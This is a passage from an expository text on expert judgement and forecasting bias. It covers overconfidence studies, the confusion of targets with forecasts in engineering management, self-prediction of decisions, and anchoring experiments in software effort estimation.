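The results were different for the questions that asked for quantities. Experts had a hit rate of 43% and novices 36%, and the experts' intervals were not reliably narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the students struggled to give wide enough intervals for the IT questions, where the true values averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. In an earlier study of exchange rate forecasts, by Önkal and colleagues (2003), experts made better single-number forecasts than novices, but the two groups' 90% intervals were similar in width and had hit rates of 40 to 56%. Experts don't always give narrower intervals than novices, but their hit rates were still far below 90% in both studies.

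People who know more give narrower intervals, even though their intervals are already too narrow. This may be because people prefer to give informative estimates as well as to receive them, as Yaniv and Foster suggest in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*. Someone who knows more about pumps can give a narrower, more useful estimate, and does so at the risk of being wrong. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* adds that the feeling of knowledge that comes with expertise tends to make people more precise, and that some kinds of experience increase confidence without increasing accuracy.

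In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict how the two groups had done on the percentage questions. The students correctly expected the experts' intervals to be narrower and better centred. They expected the experts' 90% intervals to contain the truth 75% of the time, which was about 30 percentage points too high, and the novices' to contain it 48% of the time, which was nearly right. The same degree of overconfidence is therefore likely to do more harm when it comes from an expert, because a manager will probably allow for error in a novice's range but may plan the spare parts budget around an expert's.

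### Does a higher reputation mean better estimates?

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether colleagues' opinions of an expert are a good guide to whether to trust that expert. The study involved 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, covering fields such as public health, biosecurity and weed ecology. The participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer test questions. They then estimated the answers to between five and ten factual questions from their field, discussed the group's answers and estimated again.

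Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops. This was true even where most participants were strangers who had heard one another speak for only about a minute, so a reputation can evidently form very quickly. Most people rated themselves a little lower than others did, but the gap was smaller for those with higher status.

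The ratings predicted accuracy much less well. The six correlations between status and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive value means that people with higher status were more accurate. None was statistically significant, but a group of 20 people would need a correlation of about 0.44 to reach significance, so these workshops could easily have missed a modest effect. Most of the correlations were positive, and their average, giving larger groups more weight, was about 0.19 before the discussion and 0.18 after it. Status would then account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, so picking the most respected person may be slightly better than picking someone at random.

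Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average estimate was usually at least as accurate as that of its most highly regarded member. The comparison slightly favoured the group, because it used the individual's answers from before the discussion and the group's answers from after it, and accuracy improved after discussion in every workshop. The study also scored only best guesses, not intervals. A respected expert can give an excellent best guess with far too narrow an interval, or the reverse, so the study doesn't show whether highly regarded experts are better or worse calibrated.

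*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* is firmer, concluding from several studies that there is typically no correlation between performance under uncertainty and credentials such as years of experience or the recommendation of peers. Medicine provides an exception. Winkler and Poses (1991) studied doctors' estimates of whether intensive care patients would survive, and used the doctors' titles to sort them into four levels of experience. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated, and the most senior doctors had the best overall scores, mainly because they were better at telling patients with good chances from patients with poor ones. Rank may have been a better guide there than in the workshops because intensive care doctors usually find out soon whether their patients live.

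### Why weather forecasters do well

Weather forecasters have the best record of any profession in Winkler and colleagues' review. US forecasters have routinely given probabilities of rain since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977) checked 17,514 of these forecasts from Chicago and found nearly perfect calibration. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 30%, for example, it rained about 30% of the time. Murphy and Winkler also studied forecasts of daily high and low temperatures, and found that 54% of the true values fell inside the forecasters' 50% intervals and 21% fell outside their 75% intervals.

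Meteorologists are not well calibrated on every task. When Staël von Holstein (1971) asked weather forecasters about average temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over the next five days, the true value was outside their 98% intervals 30% of the time. Winkler and colleagues compare this result to that of non-experts answering general knowledge questions. It may be partly because Staël von Holstein had the forecasters assign probabilities to fixed ranges. Forecasters in the temperature study who did something similar were also poorly calibrated, while those who chose the limits of their own intervals did well. Good calibration seems to be specific to a particular task and a familiar way of doing it.

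Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, use the word "learnability" for what makes such a task different. Forecasters have a great deal of relevant data, including the output of statistical models, and they practise putting numbers on their uncertainty. Most importantly, they soon find out what happened. The same conditions probably explain why expert bridge players are well calibrated, and may also explain why betting on horse races, where results arrive within minutes, matches the horses' real chances so well. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites a study of 19,396 observations in which the probabilities implied by bets correlated almost perfectly with the results. Those probabilities combine many people's bets, though, so individual bettors may be less well calibrated.

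Experiments also suggest that feedback improves calibration. Alpert and Raiffa told three groups of business students how they had done on their first ten questions, and the students' surprise rate fell from 34% to 19%, though it should have been close to zero. The forecasters in the share price study also spread their probabilities more widely as the sessions went on. Progress may be slower outside the laboratory. In *Redefining expertise and improving ecological judgment*, Burgman, Carr and colleagues (2011) call systematic feedback the most important difference between fields where expertise improves with time and fields where it doesn't. But they warn that substantial improvement takes many similar judgements.

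People learn from feedback only if they pay attention to it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands every week, but when Wagenaar and Keren (1986) asked them how often certain types of hand occur, they were no better calibrated than lay people. The researchers suggested that dealers have no reason to keep track of the hands. Weather forecasters have a reason to keep track of their results, because people use their forecasts and complain when the forecasts are wrong.

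Feedback can also mislead people whose actions affect the outcome. Wright and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which a busy waiter guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. They tip badly, and the waiter concludes that the guess was right. Engineers, unlike weather forecasters, can change what they make forecasts about. If an engineer predicts that a pump's seal will fail at 800 hours, the company may redesign the seal or replace it at 700. The pump then keeps running, and nobody learns whether the original seal would have failed at 800 hours.

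An even more basic problem for builders of new systems is that outcomes are few and late. Suppose an engineer's 80% intervals contain the truth only half the time, as Kahneman and Tversky's figure implies. The engineer resolves to give wider intervals if at least five of the next ten outcomes fall outside them. The rule is sensible because a well-calibrated forecaster would have that many misses only about 3% of the time, but the overconfident engineer has only a 62% chance of reaching five. A weather forecaster collects ten outcomes in ten days, whereas an engineer who sees one system into service every three years would need three decades, and by then the early systems would have little in common with the latest.

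For some technologies, experts would have to wait longer than a career to find out whether their predictions were right. Burgman, Carr and their co-authors give the example of predictions about the social and health effects of nanotechnology, which nobody will be able to check for decades.

Experts who have no outcomes to check their estimates against may rely on agreement instead, which is risky. In a European exercise from the 1980s, eight teams independently analysed the auxiliary feedwater system, a safety system, of a large French reactor. Their highest estimate of its chance of failure was 25 times the lowest, so at least one team must have been wrong by a factor of five or more, whatever the true figure was. When the teams adopted the same fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of faults that could disable the system) and the same data, their estimates became almost identical. A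 team that had seen only these later estimates might have felt very sure of its answer, but Winkler and colleagues point out that people can agree on the wrong value.

### Overconfidence without a reputation

People with no reputation to protect have surprise rates similar to those of engineers and scientists, so the experts' rates don't by themselves show expert bias. The business students in Alpert and Raiffa's study had no reputation as authorities on general knowledge, and nearly half the true values were outside their 98% intervals. The students in McKenzie and colleagues' study counted as experts on their university only because they attended it. Whatever makes ordinary people's intervals too narrow presumably affects engineers too.

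Some of the narrowness may come from random error in people's judgements rather than a general tendency to be too sure. Wright and colleagues note that such error can account for much, but not all, of the miscalibration that researchers observe. Suppose an engineer's 80% intervals have the right width on average, but half are 50% too wide and half are 50% too narrow. The wide ones will contain the truth about 95% of the time and the narrow ones about 48% of the time, because widening an interval gains fewer hits than narrowing it loses. The surprise rate will be 29% instead of 20%. An inconsistent forecaster can therefore look overconfident, although inconsistency of this size wouldn't produce a surprise rate of 50%.

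If being regarded as an expert adds to this ordinary overconfidence, one might expect experts to have lower hit rates than novices. Some do, including the Stockholm bankers. Similarly, in a study of share price forecasts by Yates and colleagues (1991), graduate students of finance were more overconfident than undergraduates. In the more direct comparisons by McKenzie and by Önkal, experts did about as well as novices or slightly better. But this doesn't rule out expert bias, because the experts' greater knowledge could offset the effect of their reputation.

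The IT professionals in McKenzie and colleagues' study answered a postal questionnaire, with no client or review board waiting for the answer. Their reputations were hardly at stake, so they probably felt little pressure to sound like experts. The study is good evidence of how knowledge affects the intervals people give, but it is little help in predicting how the same people would answer in front of a customer.

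Even when a profession's judgements are clearly biased, there may be several possible explanations. In a study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), nine doctors examined 1,531 patients and greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia. The doctors may have focused on the symptoms they saw and overlooked the significance of those that were absent, which would be a cognitive bias. Or they may have leaned towards the diagnosis because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, which would be a motivational bias. Staël von Holstein and Matheson accept that a record of past judgements alone cannot settle such questions.

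## Why would an expert describe the goal instead of the system?

An expert may describe the goal because the question sounds like one about plans. Suppose a buyer asks the manager of the pump project, "How reliable will it be?" The manager might answer with the target, the value the project aims for, which the contract sets at 1,200 hours. A forecast is a judgement of what will happen, and the evidence about this pump supports one centred on 1,000 hours. The buyer could also be asking for a commitment, a value the manager promises to deliver. A careful manager might commit to only 800 hours, because the pump has a 90% chance of lasting that long.

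A statement with "will" can be a forecast, a promise or a restatement of the specification. "It will rain tomorrow" is a forecast and "I will pay you tomorrow" is a promise, but "the pump will last 1,200 hours" could be any of the three.

People also need the answer for different purposes. Bedford and colleagues describe clients using reliability assessments both to negotiate with manufacturers and to order spare parts. Clients want a commitment when they negotiate but need a forecast when they order spares. The design team keeps comparing its estimates with the target, so an engineer fresh from a design review may have the target of 1,200 hours in mind whoever is asking. Experts can also learn to hear the question as a request for a promise if a boss has once treated their forecast as a commitment, and they will probably be more careful the next time.

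A target may not rest on evidence about the system. In Bedford and colleagues' experience, hardware companies usually reuse the previous version's reliability requirements rather than derive new ones from a systematic model. A manager who answers "1,200 hours" may therefore be repeating a number from an older contract.

### Reliability depends on later decisions

Even an engineer who understands that the buyer wants a forecast has a problem, because much of what determines the answer hasn't been decided yet. Bedford and colleagues express this as a function:

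$$r = r(d, p, u, m, c).$$

Here *r* is some measure of reliability, such as expected lifetime, and the letters in brackets stand for choices about design, production, usage, maintenance and later changes. Nobody could write this function out in full, and Bedford and colleagues offer it only as a way of thinking about the problem. But it shows that an engineer can't work out the pump's lifetime without assuming something about all five.

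It is easiest for an engineer to assume that everyone will follow the plan: the factory will use the specified seal, operators will never run the pump dry, and crews will inspect it on schedule. The engineer then calculates how reliable the pump would be under those conditions. A forecast would also have to give a probability to each of the other things people might do.

An expert can sometimes reasonably assume that a plan will be carried out. Early in a project, engineers may assume that a system's failure rate stays constant. Later, to decide how often the system needs maintenance, they may use a model in which the rate rises with age. Bedford and colleagues point out that the two models are compatible if the engineers knew from the start that someone would set the maintenance intervals to keep the rate roughly constant. The early model then already includes that future decision, and it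 is a good forecast as long as the maintenance happens.

Later decisions can also change the meaning of a range. Bedford and colleagues define "tolerance uncertainty" as the interval between the lowest and highest values that a quantity, such as a failure rate, can take across all the conditions the design permits. They add that it doesn't always make sense to put probabilities on these conditions, because the designer, the user or the maintainer can choose some of them. An engineer who says the pump will last "800 to 1,200 hours" might mean an 80% interval, or that it lasts 800 hours under the harshest permitted use and 1,200 under the gentlest. A buyer who mistakes the second range for the first will think the engineer has said how likely a short life is.

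Staël von Holstein and Matheson deal with this by separating decision variables, which the decision-maker controls, from state variables, which the environment controls. They think eliciting probabilities is meaningful only for state variables. Some quantities mix the two and have to be split. A product's price, for example, consists of a pricing strategy, which the company chooses, and the market's response to it, which the company can only forecast. For a new system, development time, cost and performance are so closely linked that the analyst may have to treat one or two of them as decisions and ask about the rest. The analyst might then ask "How reliable will it be if you launch in June on the present budget?" instead of "How reliable will it be?"

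### A forecast that depends on funding

Suppose a system needs a redesign, and the redesign has a 60% chance of funding. The system will meet its reliability target with probability 0.7 if the money comes and 0.2 if it doesn't. The forecast is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.5.$$

An engineer who assumes that the plan will hold says 0.7, which is the probability that the system will meet its target if the redesign goes ahead. A buyer who takes this as the overall forecast will expect seven out of ten such systems to succeed, when on average only five will. A manager who says "it will meet the target" assumes both that the money will come and that the redesign will work.

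The engineer's error grows as the funding becomes less certain. If *q* is the probability of funding, the forecast should be 0.2 + 0.5*q*, which reaches 0.7 only when the money is certain. With a 90% chance of funding, it would be 0.65, a difference few buyers would mind. Assuming that a plan will go ahead is therefore a harmless shortcut when the plan is nearly certain. The shortcut does the most damage early in a project, when plans are least certain and people have the least other evidence.

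The engineer may feel that funding is someone else's responsibility. Staël von Holstein and Matheson found that experts often leave out events they don't feel responsible for considering, and are then less surprised than one might expect when the true value falls outside their range. If the sponsor refuses the money and the system misses its target, the engineer can truthfully say that the 0.7 applied only to a funded redesign, and so learns nothing from the miss.

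### Can people forecast their own decisions?

For the engineer, the sponsor's decision is an uncertain event like any other, but the sponsor is the one who will make it. Bedford and colleagues call people's uncertainty about their own actions "volitional uncertainty". Following a 2001 textbook by Bedford and Roger Cooke, they hold that subjective probability cannot measure this uncertainty, although an independent observer can assess it. If they are right, the engineer can put the chance of funding at 60%, but the sponsor cannot assign it a probability.

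Their reason comes from how analysts measure subjective probabilities. One method is to offer a person two bets with the same prize and see which they prefer. In *An Introduction to Uncertainty, Probability and Decision Making*, Bedford and Cooke give the example of a person who can choose to win $1,000,000 either if they clean their cellar next weekend or if the Dow Jones share index is lower at the end of the week. Almost anyone would choose the cellar and then clean it, which implies that they think a clean cellar is more likely than a fall in the index. If the prize is $1, the same person may prefer to bet on the index, which implies the opposite. The size of the prize shouldn't affect a probability, but here it affects whether the person cleans the cellar. Bedford and Cooke conclude that a person's probability for their own actions is a meaningless concept.

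In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) replies to the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who had argued along similar lines. Spohn argued that people's willingness to bet on their own action depends on how much they stand to gain, whatever the odds. In Rabinowicz's example, someone would need to gain more than 4 units to make an action worth doing. They would take a bet that costs 10 and pays 15, and do the action, because they would gain 5. They would refuse a bet that costs 4 and pays 6, which has the same odds, because they would gain only 2. No odds could therefore represent how likely they think the action is.

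Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure these probabilities, but he thinks there is still something to measure. In his view, a probability is the strength of a belief, and betting is only one way to express a belief. If offering a bet changes the belief, the measurement has failed. This seems right, since a drop of water has a temperature even if a hot thermometer would warm it and give a false reading.

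Rabinowicz also suggests a bet that would avoid the problem. The person agrees to a price at which they will either buy or sell a bet on their own action, without knowing which the other party will demand. Since they don't know whether they will profit from doing the action or from not doing it, the deal gives them no new reason to do either. If they judge the deal by its worst case, they will accept it only when the price, as a share of the prize, equals their probability of doing the action. He admits that people would rarely be so ignorant of what the other party will demand, so the bet has little practical use. Still, it shows that such probabilities can have some connection with betting.

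In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answered that people could assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between, but that these would be useless for making the choice. Rabinowicz thinks they can help people avoid wasting time on options they are unlikely to choose. But Levi does not object to probabilities when a person is predicting rather than choosing. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi says that people can view their own future choices in the same way as the choices of others.

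This concession matters more for elicitation than the rest of the dispute. A manager who is asked in January whether they will cut the inspection budget in October is not yet making that decision, so even by Levi's standards they can give a probability. Philosophers still disagree about whether people can assign probabilities to choices they are making now. According to Vavova, Alan Hájek thinks that banning such probabilities conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory, and in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) he argues that they have many possible uses. Liu and Price defend the ban, but they base it on how people know their own present states of mind, so the manager can still predict the October decision. Bedford and Cooke's claim therefore looks too strong for most decisions that shape a system over years of development, though it is more plausible for a decision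 that the manager is making during the interview.

The strong version also has an awkward consequence. In a note, Rabinowicz points out that people who have no probability for an option can't have one for anything that depends on it either, because the second would reveal the first. Suppose the sponsor accepts the figures of 0.7 and 0.2 and puts the system's overall chance of meeting its target at 0.5. The sponsor's probability of providing the money must then be

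$$\frac{0.5 - 0.2}{0.7 - 0.2} = 0.6.$$

If the claim about volitional uncertainty were true, a sponsor would have no probability for the funding decision and so could not forecast the system at all. The people with the most control over a system would then be the least able to say how it will turn out. They could still supply the conditional probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2, and someone else could supply the 60% probability of funding.

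A simpler reason to ask someone else is that people may have probabilities for their own decisions but poor ones. University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) reports an experiment by the economists Chad Kendall and Anujit Chakraborty, which found that most people can't think ahead to their own future actions and use that foresight to decide better today. But *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that even an outsider with full information about the person and the situation won't always be able to predict a free choice. One difficulty is that a person who hears the prediction may react to it. If an analyst tells a sponsor that the redesign has a 60% chance of funding, for example, the sponsor may respond by settling the matter that afternoon.

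### When is the goal a fair answer?

Some philosophers think that people shouldn't answer questions about their own conduct with a forecast. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) says that people can form a view of their own future by considering the evidence about what they will do or by deciding what to do. A view formed by deciding rests on reasons for acting rather than on evidence. In these terms, the manager who says "1,200 hours" has answered the question of whether to make the pump last that long.

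In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler defend this kind of answer with the example of a marathon that allocates places by lottery. A runner has an 80% chance of getting a place, and anyone who gets one has an 80% chance of running if nothing outside their control prevents it. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but they argue that the runner should treat them differently. The runner can only predict the result of the lottery, but should decide whether to run, because that is up to the runner. Someone who says "I will run, though there is a 20% chance that I won't" has an incoherent view of the future. The difficulty of a marathon is a reason to train hard or join a running group, and Marušić and Schwenkler think that people who treat it as grounds for a prediction are evading responsibility.

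*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) raises a similar worry, that people who treat their future choices as mere features of their situation seem to deny responsibility for them. This may explain much of management bias. A conscientious project leader may refuse to say "There is a 40% chance that I'll cut the inspections" because it sounds like an excuse prepared in advance. If so, the leaders who take their targets most seriously could give the worst forecasts.

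But the marathon argument justifies much less than the manager needs. Most of what determines the pump's lifetime, including the suppliers, the maintenance crews and the sponsor, is like the lottery, and Marušić and Schwenkler agree that people should predict such things. They also accept that the 20% chance of failure prevents the runner from knowing that they will run. They compare the runner to someone who has done a long calculation correctly but doesn't know that the answer is right, because they have evidence that they often make mistakes. The manager may be entitled to say "we will make it last 1,200 hours", but a buyer who has to order spares needs the odds, as the bookmaker does.

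A better defence is that a capable team's intention is evidence about the outcome. A team that means to reach 1,200 hours will test the pump, find out what fails and change it. Bedford and colleagues argue that designing to meet a reliability requirement is more like a control process than estimating an unknown quantity. Engineers assess the design against the requirement. If it falls short, they change it and assess it again.

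Suppose the present design has a 10% chance of meeting the target, and the team has the time and money for up to three redesigns, each with a 40% chance of success if the earlier versions have failed. The chance that the team gets there in the end is

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.6^3 \approx 0.81.$$

An outsider who looked only at the current drawings would estimate 10% and be badly wrong. The manager who says "it will meet the target" is overconfident, but closer to the truth. In a case like this, the goal is better evidence about the finished system than the current design is.

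The defence depends on the team being able to keep trying. If there is money for only one redesign, the chance of success falls to 46%. It will also be lower than the formula implies if the attempts share a weakness, such as a seal material that wears out too soon in every version. Further attempts cannot help if earlier choices have left no feasible solution, which is when Bedford and colleagues say a design process fails.

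The team must also be able to tell when it has failed. Measurements from production and use can influence the design only if those phases overlap with it. Much of the information that engineers feed back is therefore judgement, as Bedford and colleagues note. Management bias is especially harmful here because if engineers report the target as their estimate, the pump will seem to meet its requirement and nobody will redesign it.

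A statement of intention is good evidence only if the manager would have been much less likely to make it about a weaker project. Suppose half of all projects meet their targets, and 95% of the managers of those projects say in advance that they will. If only 30% of the managers of failing projects say the same, the statement should raise a buyer's estimate of the chance of success from 50% to 76%. But if the contract more or less obliges everyone to say it, so that 90% of the managers of failing projects do, the estimate should rise only to 51%. A buyer can learn more from the budget for redesigns and the dates of the tests than from the manager's assurance.

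None of this justifies the engineer's judgement in the funding example. The 0.7 figure already accounts for what a capable team could do with the money, and the team's determination to succeed is little evidence about whether the sponsor will pay.

### Errors that resemble management bias

Several other errors can produce the same answer. Suppose a system is due in June under its contract, the evidence points to September, and a manager asked for the likely date says June. The table gives five possible explanations.

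| Error | What the manager believes | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Management bias | The plan is to finish in June, and the manager has not considered separately when the work is likely to end | A different contract date |
| Planning fallacy | June is likely, because each possible delay seems improbable | A full list of possible delays |
| Wishful thinking | June is likely, because the manager wants it to be | Having nothing to gain from an early finish |
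| Fear of superiors | September is likely, but it would be dangerous to say so | A credible promise of anonymity |
| Deliberate misstatement | September is likely, but saying so would cost the project its approval | Approval that does not depend on the date |

These are pure cases, and a real manager may combine several of them. The planning fallacy, which the SRI manual calls planning bias, is particularly hard to separate from management bias because the manager may have written the optimistic plan that set the contract date, making the target and the sincere estimate the same. If the client then moved the contract date to August and nothing else changed, a manager with the planning fallacy would still expect to finish in June, while one with management bias would now say August. But a later deadline may lead the team to work more slowly, in which case a later forecast would be correct.

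A target can also affect people who don't believe in it. Staël von Holstein and Matheson's manual describes commitments, promises and deadlines as natural anchors, meaning starting points from which people adjust too little. In its example, a person recalls that the first estimate for a project was $35 million, knows it was unrealistic, and guesses $45 million. Such guesses are usually too low. This person has rejected the goal and tried to make a forecast, so the error is cognitive. Experiments that give people a known target can measure how far it shifts their estimates.

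Wishful thinking comes from what people want, whether or not anyone has set a target, so a shareholder with no part in the project can engage in it. A manager can show management bias without wishful thinking, by dutifully repeating a June deadline that they would be glad to miss.

Fear is different because the manager has a forecast but hides it. GAO counts this as motivational bias whether or not the threat is justified, so it can happen even under a boss who would have been happy to hear "September". Frightened people say what they think their superiors want to hear, which is often the target date but could be much later than September if the boss hopes to cancel the project.

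Deliberate misstatement can sound like an honest mistake. In the funding example, an engineer who works out the forecast as 0.5 but says 0.7 to protect the redesign is lying, while one who says 0.7 because they assume the redesign will happen is not. Some cases fall in between. PBL lists wanting to influence a decision and having taken a strong stand among the reasons for motivational bias. A manager who promised the board a June date last year may go on defending it long after starting to doubt it, without ever deciding to deceive anyone.

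Later accounts of the SRI interview classify management bias as motivational, but this fits only some cases. A manager may say June because they thought the question was about the schedule. They aren't hiding a forecast and may expect no reward for their answer, and they would probably say September if asked when they would tell a friend to expect the system. If they still say June after the question is clearly explained, a motive or a sincere error becomes more likely.

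### Why some managers forecast too cautiously

Managers sometimes have a reason to forecast a worse outcome than they expect. PBL notes that people who expect to be judged by the outcome may make conservative estimates. A clear example is the manager in the SRI manual who always forecast costs too high. Staël von Holstein and Matheson add that some organisations punish anyone who underestimates.

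This behaviour is rational if the manager treats the forecast as a commitment. Suppose the pump manager suffers nine times as much for each hour by which the pump falls short of the stated lifetime as for each hour by which it exceeds it. The manager does best to choose the lifetime *x* at which the two risks balance:

$$9 \times P(\text{lifetime} < x) = 1 \times P(\text{lifetime} > x).$$

Suppose a pump has a 10% chance of failing before 800 hours. Its manager may believe it is as likely as not to last 1,000 hours, but 800 is the sensible number to promise. A manager who expects people to treat any number as a promise will therefore say 800.

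This caution makes the manager's figure less useful as a forecast. A buyer who needs 10,000 hours of pumping would expect to use about ten pumps if each lasts 1,000 hours on average, but would budget for twelve or thirteen based on the manager's lower figure. If the buyer suspects that managers leave themselves a margin, the buyer may start to assume that pumps last longer than managers say. An honest manager then has to understate the lifetime too, or the buyer will plan on one that is too long.

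The same manager can be too optimistic at one stage of a project and too cautious at another. Before approval, forecasting a low cost or an early date helps to win the contract, and the penalty for missing it is far off. After approval, the manager gains nothing by promising more and will have to answer for any shortfall. An analyst who assumed that all managers are optimists and made every forecast more pessimistic would therefore make some of the later ones less accurate.

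A manager may also not want to beat a forecast by too much. Bedford and colleagues observe that organisations frequently revise their requirements based on experience with earlier generations of a system. A manager who promises 800 hours and delivers 1,300 may be required to deliver 1,300 in the next contract.

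## How far does a known target shift an estimate?

In experiments, software developers who saw a client's guess moved their estimates between about a fifth and nearly nine-tenths of the way towards it. The experimenters gave everyone the same project description and changed only the accompanying number, so people's knowledge of the project can't explain the difference. Most of these studies collected single best estimates, though Benson and Nichols's 1982 study, an early exception, examined motivational bias in whole probability distributions.

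To compare the studies, let *a* be the typical estimate of people who saw no number, *b* the typical estimate of people who saw one, and *t* the number itself. The share of the gap that the estimates closed is

$$\frac{b - a}{t - a}.$$

A share of 0 means that people ignored the number, and a share of 1 means that they typically gave it as their estimate, as a manager with management bias would. The evidence supports 1,000 hours for the pump and the contract requires 1,200, so an engineer who closes a quarter of the gap will say 1,050. That is 50 hours above what the evidence supports, but the pump has only a 37% chance of lasting that long.

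### A guess from an inexperienced manager

Aranda and Easterbrook tested how a number from someone with no authority on the subject affects an estimate (*Anchoring and adjustment in software estimation*, 2005, with details in Aranda's thesis of the same title and year). The 23 participants, mostly graduate students in computer science, read thirteen pages about a program for analysing trade statistics and estimated how many months it would take to deliver. The text had three versions, which differed only in one remark. In two of them, a manager at the client organisation admitted to having no experience with software projects but guessed that this one would take about two months in one version and about 20 months in the other. In the third, the manager made no guess.

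People who read no guess estimated 8.3 months on average, those who read a guess of two months estimated 6.8, and those who read a guess of 20 months estimated 17.4. Each group had only six to nine people, so the difference between 6.8 and 8.3 could easily be chance, but the effect of the 20-month guess was too large for that.

Nobody in the two-month group repeated the manager's figure, since the shortest estimate in the study was three months. This matters because a group's average can shift even when most of its members are unaffected. If a quarter of a group gave the target and everyone else ignored it, the average would move a quarter of the way to the target.

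Participants also said how far off their estimates might be, and their answers averaged 26% in either direction. These margins were too small to make up for the effect of the guess. On average, the two-month group allowed for a duration of at most 8.7 months, while the 20-month group allowed for at least 12.8 months. Both groups were estimating the same project, so at least one of them was badly wrong. Participants seem to have set their ranges around estimates that the guess had already shifted.

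### Do experience and warnings help?

Experience made little difference in Aranda's study. Just over half the participants had estimated real projects before, and their estimates averaged 7.8 months with the low guess, 9.0 with no guess and 17.8 with the high guess. These groups were even smaller, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit from experience.

A known target can also shift professionals' estimates, even when they are explicitly told to ignore it. Jørgensen (2008), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*, describes an experiment at a seminar for software professionals. Some were told that the customer thought 1,000 hours of work was a reasonable estimate, and others that the customer thought 50 was. Both groups were also told that the customer knew very little about the matter and that they must not let this expectation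 affect their estimates. The first group's estimates still averaged 555 hours, and the second group's 99. Most participants said that the number had not affected them at all, and none thought it had affected them much.

Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004), in *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates*, likewise found that customers' expectations affected the estimates of professionals who knew those expectations were uninformative. Absurd numbers also affect estimates. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) describe in *Time Predictions*, professionals read that a customer expected a task to take 800, 40 or only 4 hours, and they too were told to disregard the number. The table gives averages for the first two studies and medians for the third.

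| Study | Number mentioned | Estimate without it | Estimate with it | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aranda | 2 months | 8.3 months | 6.8 months | 24% |
| Aranda | 20 months | 8.3 months | 17.4 months | 78% |
| Jørgensen | 50 hours | 456 hours | 99 hours | 88% |
| Jørgensen | 1,000 hours | 456 hours | 555 hours | 18% |
| Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen | 4 hours | 160 hours | 60 hours | 64% |
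| Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen | 40 hours | 160 hours | 100 hours | 50% |
| Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen | 800 hours | 160 hours | 300 hours | 22% |

The shares vary too much for an analyst to use any of them as a correction. Low numbers affected the professionals more than high ones did, although this is partly arithmetic. Going from 160 to 300 hours nearly doubles an estimate but covers little of the distance to 800. In Aranda's study, however, the high number had more effect. He suggests that people may be optimistic even without a prompt, in which case a low guess would barely change their estimates.

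Training seems to work better than a warning. Developers who have attended a workshop on biases are less affected by a misleading number, though it still affects them.

### When companies estimate for a paying client

People at a seminar have little time, usually work alone and lose nothing by being wrong. To find out what happens in ordinary work, Jørgensen and his colleague Stein Grimstad paid 46 software companies, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, about $1,500 on average to estimate the same five projects. The companies believed this was a normal job but knew they wouldn't be invited to build the systems, so a low figure couldn't win them a contract.

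For one project, half the companies read that the client had a preliminary budget of $10,000, enough for about 100 hours of work. They also read that the budget was not based on any knowledge of the cost and that the client would extend it if necessary. Their median estimate was 724 hours, compared with 956 from the other companies, which is 27% of the way from 956 to 100. At the seminar, a number proportionally about as far below the unprompted estimate had shifted estimates 88% of the way.

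Even the 27% is uncertain. Jørgensen called the budget's effect significant in 2008, but *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Jørgensen and Grimstad, 2011) reports that only a short schedule had a large and statistically significant effect. The companies' estimates for the project with the budget ranged from 240 to 3,371 hours, so two random groups of 23 could differ a good deal by chance.

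The short schedule concerned another project. Some companies read that the client expected work to start on 3 February and the system to launch on 23 February. Their median estimate was 142 hours, a third lower than the other companies' 214 hours. A rush should increase the hours, if anything, because more people must work at once and coordinate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite an experiment with Lego models in which two-person teams used 36 minutes of labour in total and four-person teams used 53. The companies may have assumed that a client in such a hurry would accept a simpler system, which would make their lower estimates partly reasonable.

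In *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, Jørgensen and Grimstad conclude that completely irrelevant information affects estimates much less in the field than in the laboratory. But information that is relevant to the work and misleading about the effort can still shift an estimate a lot. Engineering targets are usually like this. A pump designer has to know that the contract requires 1,200 hours, so the designer can't dismiss the figure as irrelevant.

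Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also describe a Norwegian public agency that announced an initial budget of €25 million when it invited bids for a software project. The bids were typically close to that figure. The agency cancelled the project after the cost had reached about €80 million, and later restarted it. Unlike the 46 companies, these bidders were competing for the work and had an obvious reason to stay near the client's budget, so we can't tell from this case how much of the error was sincere.

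Moving an estimate towards a target isn't always a mistake. As Aranda points out, a team with a low estimate may build a smaller or worse system to stay within it, and the estimate then comes true. But in most of these experiments, the client wanted a realistic estimate for a fixed set of requirements. Companies that could meet the 100-hour budget only by leaving out functions should still have estimated the hours for the full system.

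### Best-case plans and realistic forecasts

A target can also affect a forecast without anyone mentioning a number, when people describe how they plan for a job to go instead of how it is likely to go.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross found in 1994 that students typically finished their theses later than they had predicted. On average, the students took even longer than they had predicted for the case where everything went as badly as possible. They had expected to finish later if things went badly, but their worst case was too mild.

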